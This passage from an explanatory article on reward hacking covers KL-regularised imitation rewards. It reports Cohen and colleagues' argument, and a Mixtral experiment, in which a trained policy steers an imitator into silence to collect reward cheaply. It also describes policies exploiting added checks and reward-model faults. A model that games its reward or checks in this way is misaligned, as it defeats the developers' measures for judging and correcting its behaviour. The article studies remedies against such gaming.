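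Their theorem concerns an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The demonstrations can't rule out this variant because they don't include the event. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the variant keeps at least about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight. A policy can then switch to the high-reward behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened run out extremely slowly.

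The conclusion assumes that the reward has a short description, that nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, that the policy can find that behaviour, and that a simple unprecedented event occurs. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student played by the base model, and rewarded the policy when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1.

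With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the policy used much of the limit early on to switch to silence. The student fell silent too, and staying silent added almost no KL because each silence made the next more predictable. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy moved partly towards silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's conversations 88.7% of the time against the 20-nat policy and 84.7% against the 10-nat policy. Longer conversations with the same total limit did not weaken the effect, which is a reason to track total KL instead of the average per token.

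The experiment supports the claim that a policy can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show a policy waiting for an unprecedented event, and its reward was not a likelihood. A likelihood reward would probably make the problem worse, since predictable silence would also raise the reward. The paper seems to have received no direct published reply, but the worked example partly answers its objection, because a very tight limit improves the outputs there. The objection is strongest against loose limits that developers rely on to prevent rare but serious harm.

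### Pessimistic rewards and ensembles

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes how people act, limiting the policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from people. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability. This is the strongest guarantee of any remedy discussed here, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

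As a rough substitute, a developer can use an ensemble, fitting several models to the references and taking the lowest of their log-probabilities as the reward. If a second model gave the empty output a probability of 0.0001, that output's reward would fall to -9.21, well below those of the good answers. But if both models learned from the same blank references, both would give it a probability of about 0.01, and its reward would stay the same. An ensemble therefore helps with errors that differ between models, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a failure could be catastrophic.

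Other methods build the caution into a single reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overestimates, and policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique that normally rewards a policy for novelty to make best-of-n selection more cautious by penalising unfamiliar text. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting, which it describes as an unrealistic model of language. The penalty would also do little to prevent empty outputs if the references had made them familiar.

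### Learning from bad outputs and adding a check

The developer can also collect the policy's own high-scoring outputs, have people label the bad ones, and update the reward. Maximum likelihood cannot use text marked as bad, so a likelihood reward needs either an extra term that lowers the text's probability or a separate classifier. One such correction would be enough in the worked example, but real models have many faults, and after one is corrected the policy learns to exploit another. In different runs, the translation policy of Pang and colleagues overused ellipses, the word "conduct" and the phrase "in accordance with". They consider repeated labelling effective if the developer can afford many rounds, but it offers no guarantee against faults that have yet to appear.

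Adding an independent check to the reward, such as a test of correctness or a rating from another model, changes which output scores highest. If a passing output earns a fixed bonus, the bonus must exceed the worst output's log-likelihood advantage. That advantage is only 2.35 nats in the worked example, but a 500-token answer that averages half a nat of surprisal per token scores about 245 nats below an empty output with a probability of 0.01. It is safer to use the check as a filter, so that every output that fails scores below every output that passes. The best policy then always passes the check if it can, although this guarantees only what the check measures.

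The check should come from a different source than the fitted model. He et al. found that, when small and medium GPT-2 models were used to score text, the text that scored best under each came from a generator built on that same model, not from a larger one. Once a check is part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too, so the developer needs a separate measure to decide when to stop training.
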